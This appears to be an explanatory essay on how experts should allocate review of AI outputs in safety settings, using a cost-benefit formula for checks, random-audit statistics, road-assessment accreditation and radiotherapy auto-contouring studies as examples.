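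An expert with six years of driving experience assessed the masks in 100 images. The masks' accuracy was 97.0% for roads, 78.0% for people and 54.8% for pavements. Two experts then rated the system's risk judgements in 50 videos from 1 (extremely conservative) to 7 (extremely aggressive). The average rating was 3.07, which Xiang and colleagues interpret as reasonable and slightly conservative.

The images and videos came from different datasets, so the results can't show whether poor pavement masks led to poor warnings. This link is the most important one to test because the system uses those masks to determine whether someone is on the pavement or in the road. If the experts had corrected the pavement masks in the 50 videos and rerun the language model, they could have counted how many warnings changed.

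Errors in opposite directions may also cancel out in the average rating, since a video rated 1 and another rated 5 average 3. The detector found only 57.5% of the pedestrians in its test. Xiang and colleagues plausibly argue that many of those it missed were distant and relatively safe, but they didn't trace how these misses affected the warnings.

The system was still useful. In a laboratory study with valid data from 36 drivers, drivers answered 67% of questions about pedestrian risks correctly with the warnings and 55% with a basic display. This is good evidence that the system as a whole helps, but it doesn't show which part an expert should improve next.

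### The value of one check

Once a site knows which errors matter, it can estimate what a check is worth. Let p be the probability that the verdict is wrong, and d the probability that the reviewer repairs a wrong verdict. If a wrong verdict causes a loss L, the expected benefit is p·d·L. But the reviewer may also spoil a correct verdict. If this happens with probability f, the expected harm is (1 − p)·f·L. The reviewer's time costs c in either case, so the value of the check is

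V = p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L − c

The following inputs are illustrative, not measured: d = 0.75, f = 0.01, L = 100 and c = 0.5. If 2% of all verdicts are wrong, checking everything gains

0.02 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 100 − 0.5 = 1.5 − 0.98 − 0.5 = 0.02

per case. If 20% of the flagged verdicts are wrong, checking one of those gains 15 − 0.8 − 0.5 = 13.7.

The difference is easier to see with 1,000 verdicts, 20 of them wrong, and 50 review flags that catch half of the errors.

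| Verdicts checked | Number | Wrong | Gain per check | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 50 | 10 | 13.7 | 685 |
| Unflagged | 950 | 10 | −0.7 | −665 |
| All | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 20 |

Checking every case produces almost no net gain because reviewing the unflagged cases cancels nearly all the gain from reviewing the flagged ones. In the unflagged cases, the reviewer corrects seven or eight of the ten errors but makes about nine correct verdicts wrong.

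Setting V to zero gives the error rate at which a check starts to pay:

p = (f + c/L) / (d + f)

With these inputs, it is about 2%. Reviewers are also likely to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, as the mammography experiments showed. If d fell from 0.75 to 0.70, checking everything would lose 0.08 per case.

High stakes alone don't justify checking everything. However large L becomes, the break-even error rate never falls below f / (d + f), which is 1.3% here, because a larger loss also increases the harm done when reviewers spoil good outputs. Reducing f to 0.001 would lower this minimum to 0.13%. Sites therefore need to measure how often reviewers spoil good outputs, by mixing known good cases with the planted errors.

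The formula assumes that both kinds of wrong verdict cause the same loss, which is rarely true of a safety rule. Suppose a missed violation costs 100 and a false alarm 10, and 2% of verdicts are wrong whichever way they go. Checking a "complied" verdict can reveal a missed violation and at worst creates a false alarm, so it gains

0.02 × 0.75 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.01 × 10 − 0.5 ≈ 0.9

Checking a "violated" verdict can remove a false alarm but may also overturn a true violation, so it loses about 1.3. If error rates are equal, the expert should therefore spend more time on "complied" verdicts.

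Scarce expert time should go first to the cases with the highest gain per minute. A 30-second check that gains 13.7 is a better use of time than spending five minutes redrawing a mask to gain 40.

### One mask or every later case?

Some repairs keep working after the expert has finished.

| What the expert corrects | What the correction affects | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| One mask in live operation | One verdict, or a few from neighbouring frames | Have a second person check a sample |
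| The camera's horizon setting | Every later frame from that camera | Measure known positions on the floor |
| A labelling guideline | Every mask drawn under it, and the models trained on them | Have several people label the same images |
| A safety rule | Every later case to which it applies | Rerun stored cases and recent recordings |

If a check takes 30 seconds, about as long as Meta's annotators needed to confirm that an object was absent, a reviewer can check 120 flagged verdicts in an hour. With the earlier inputs, 24 of them are wrong, and the reviewer corrects 18 of these but spoils about one correct verdict. An exemption for forklift drivers might take four hours to write and test. If it corrects 3% of the 10,000 cases that arise each month, it corrects 300 verdicts in the first month, or 75 for each hour of work, and continues to correct verdicts in later months without further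 effort.

A wrong rule affects as many verdicts as a correct one. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false alarm, an exemption that removes 300 false alarms a month does net harm if it also removes more than 30 true violations, so it makes sense to spend much of those four hours on testing. A second check of a rule takes very little time relative to the possible gain, whereas a second check of a mask that affects one verdict would use up a large share of it.

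This advantage shrinks as the rules improve. The first few exceptions may remove most recurring errors, and another rule change might then affect only two or three cases a year. Tracing a new batch of wrong verdicts to their causes every few months would show when masks have become a larger problem than rules. A live alarm with someone in danger comes first, whatever its long-term value.

### Random audits of unflagged outputs

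All of these calculations need an estimate of how many unflagged verdicts are wrong. Conformal risk control can limit the average share of errors that go unflagged, but only while new cases resemble the calibration cases. A random audit tests the current output directly.

If the true error rate is p, the probability of finding no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

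p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 cases contain no errors, the limit is 0.99%, or roughly 3 divided by the number of cases. One error in 300 would raise it to about 1.6%. In the example above, checking is worthwhile only if at least 2% of the verdicts are wrong, so about 150 cases without an error would be enough to justify leaving the rest unchecked.

An error rate of 1% may still be too high, since a camera that records 864,000 frames a day would produce up to 8,640 bad frames daily. Auditors need about 3,000 clean cases to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If they catch only 70% of errors, 300 apparently clean cases put the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4%.

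The sample must also cover the conditions that matter. One frame from each of 300 separate encounters is a better sample than 300 consecutive frames. If only 15 of those encounters come from the night shift, finding no errors in them puts the upper limit on that shift's error rate at 18%. If dark aisles are a concern, reviewers should draw a separate sample from them.

Auditors also need a reference that doesn't depend on the output they are checking, or on one person's earlier work. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI-based auto-segmentation algorithm* (Temple and Rowbottom, 2024) compared AI outlines of four organs in 500 head and neck cancer patients with outlines drawn by experts, and found 44 serious mismatches. An expert inspected each one and concluded that the human outline was at fault in 20. If the hospital had treated the human outlines as correct, it would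 have counted 44 AI failures instead of 24.

That procedure could not find errors that the AI and the human shared, because only mismatches went to the expert. A warehouse could get a more independent reference from measured floor positions, a second camera, or a click on the worker's feet made before the mask appears.

### How road assessors check their coding

The International Road Assessment Programme (iRAP) checks the people and systems that supply scene facts before it applies its rules. Its star ratings describe how safe a road is for its users. Coders record the features of each 100 m segment from images, and iRAP's ViDA software combines these with other data to calculate the rating. According to Transoft Solutions' *Transoft Receives AiRAP Accreditation*, coders record more than 50 features per segment. That is more than 500 entries per kilometre, so a second person could not easily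 repeat all the work.

iRAP trains coders on practice images before they work on real projects. One course has five assignments of ten images each, with feedback from assessors. iRAP accredits practitioners separately for surveying roads, coding features and analysing results, and it also accredits the inspection systems they use. Its star rating manual includes quality assurance in the process of producing a rating, along with data upload and analysis.

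The programme accredits automated coding feature by feature. A brochure from Transoft Solutions, which sells such a system, lists 20 features that the system helps to code, at different levels of accreditation. The system covers the number of lanes and street lighting on all roads, but it covers pedestrian crossings only partly and only on rural roads. Human coders can then spend more time on the features the software doesn't cover.

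This would suit a warehouse well, because a pipeline may be good at finding forklifts but poor at recognising raised loads, and a single accuracy figure wouldn't show the difference. The site could approve each scene fact separately, for the cameras and lighting it was tested with, and have people check the others. But accreditation shows what a coder or system can do under test conditions, so it doesn't replace an audit of the actual work.

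### Should experts inspect every AI contour?

In radiotherapy, experts usually inspect every organ outline, or contour, that AI produces. Temple and Rowbottom argue for replacing this with checks that depend on risk. In their study, 24 of the 2,000 contours (1.2%) were genuine failures, with rates from 0.4% for the brainstem to 2.2% for the jawbone. They point out that people easily miss such rare errors, and that adding more checks creates a lot of work for little benefit. Twenty-two of the 24 failures had a visible explanation (unusual anatomy, dental artefacts or the patient's position), which suggests staff could select many of the risky scans in advance.

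The study counted only gross failures, meaning Dice scores more than three standard deviations below the software's average for that organ. For the right parotid, a salivary gland, the average was 0.74 and the limit 0.51, so a contour scoring 0.55 did not count as a failure. Temple and Rowbottom acknowledge that smaller errors can also matter clinically.

A rate per contour also understates the risk per patient. The software can outline 22 structures, and if each outline had an independent 1.2% chance of gross failure, 23% of patients would have at least one. The true share is probably lower because failures tend to cluster in unusual patients, but it could be well above 1.2%.

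Later evidence gives more reason for caution. In *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning-based auto-segmentation software*, Tozuka, Saito and colleagues (2026) tested another product on 69 patients, deliberately including many with implants, collapsed lungs or other complications. Four reviewers rated the contours, and a contour failed if at least two thought that it needed complete redrawing or that the software had not recognised the organ.

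| Organ | Failures in typical cases | Failures in atypical cases |
|---|---|---|
| Aorta | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Oesophagus | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| Heart | 0% | 26.7% |
| Seminal vesicles | 0% | 37.5% |
| Prostate | 0% | 0% |

These rates are not comparable with the 1.2%, because the software, the organs and the definition of failure all differ. The table supports concentrating on unusual cases, but also shows that this isn't enough for every organ. The oesophagus is hard to see on these scans even in typical patients.

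Tozuka and colleagues also tested whether contour errors changed which dose limits a plan appeared to meet. For 34 patients, they checked the planned radiation doses against seven limits for the bladder and rectum, first using the expert's contour and then the unedited AI contour. The result changed in 15 of the 238 comparisons. In 14 of these, the AI contour made an acceptable plan appear to break a limit. In the other, the AI contour left out the part of the rectum next to the area receiving the highest dose, so the calculated dose was 4.25 gray too low and a real violation was missed.

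The paper marks only two of those 15 changes as involving contours that the reviewers had rated as failures. A contour could pass and still need some editing, so normal correction might have prevented some of the other 13. Even so, a general look at each contour seems a poor way to find the errors that change a verdict. Tozuka and colleagues recommend prioritizing atypical cases and organs where the dose changes sharply over a short distance. The warehouse equivalent is to inspect the feet of workers close to the 3 m limit. Two of the paper's authors hold stock in the company that makes the software, but this is unlikely to explain findings that are unfavorable to the product.

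The evidence therefore supports inspecting some contours less thoroughly than others, but it doesn't yet support leaving most of them unreviewed. In medicine, a quick look at every case may still be worthwhile, even at an error rate of 1.2%, because a reviewer will rarely turn a good contour into a gross failure (f is low).

A hospital would need a large local audit before it stopped checking a category of scans altogether. Tozuka and colleagues found no failures in typical pelvic scans, but with only ten such patients, the upper limit on the share of patients with a failed contour is 26%.
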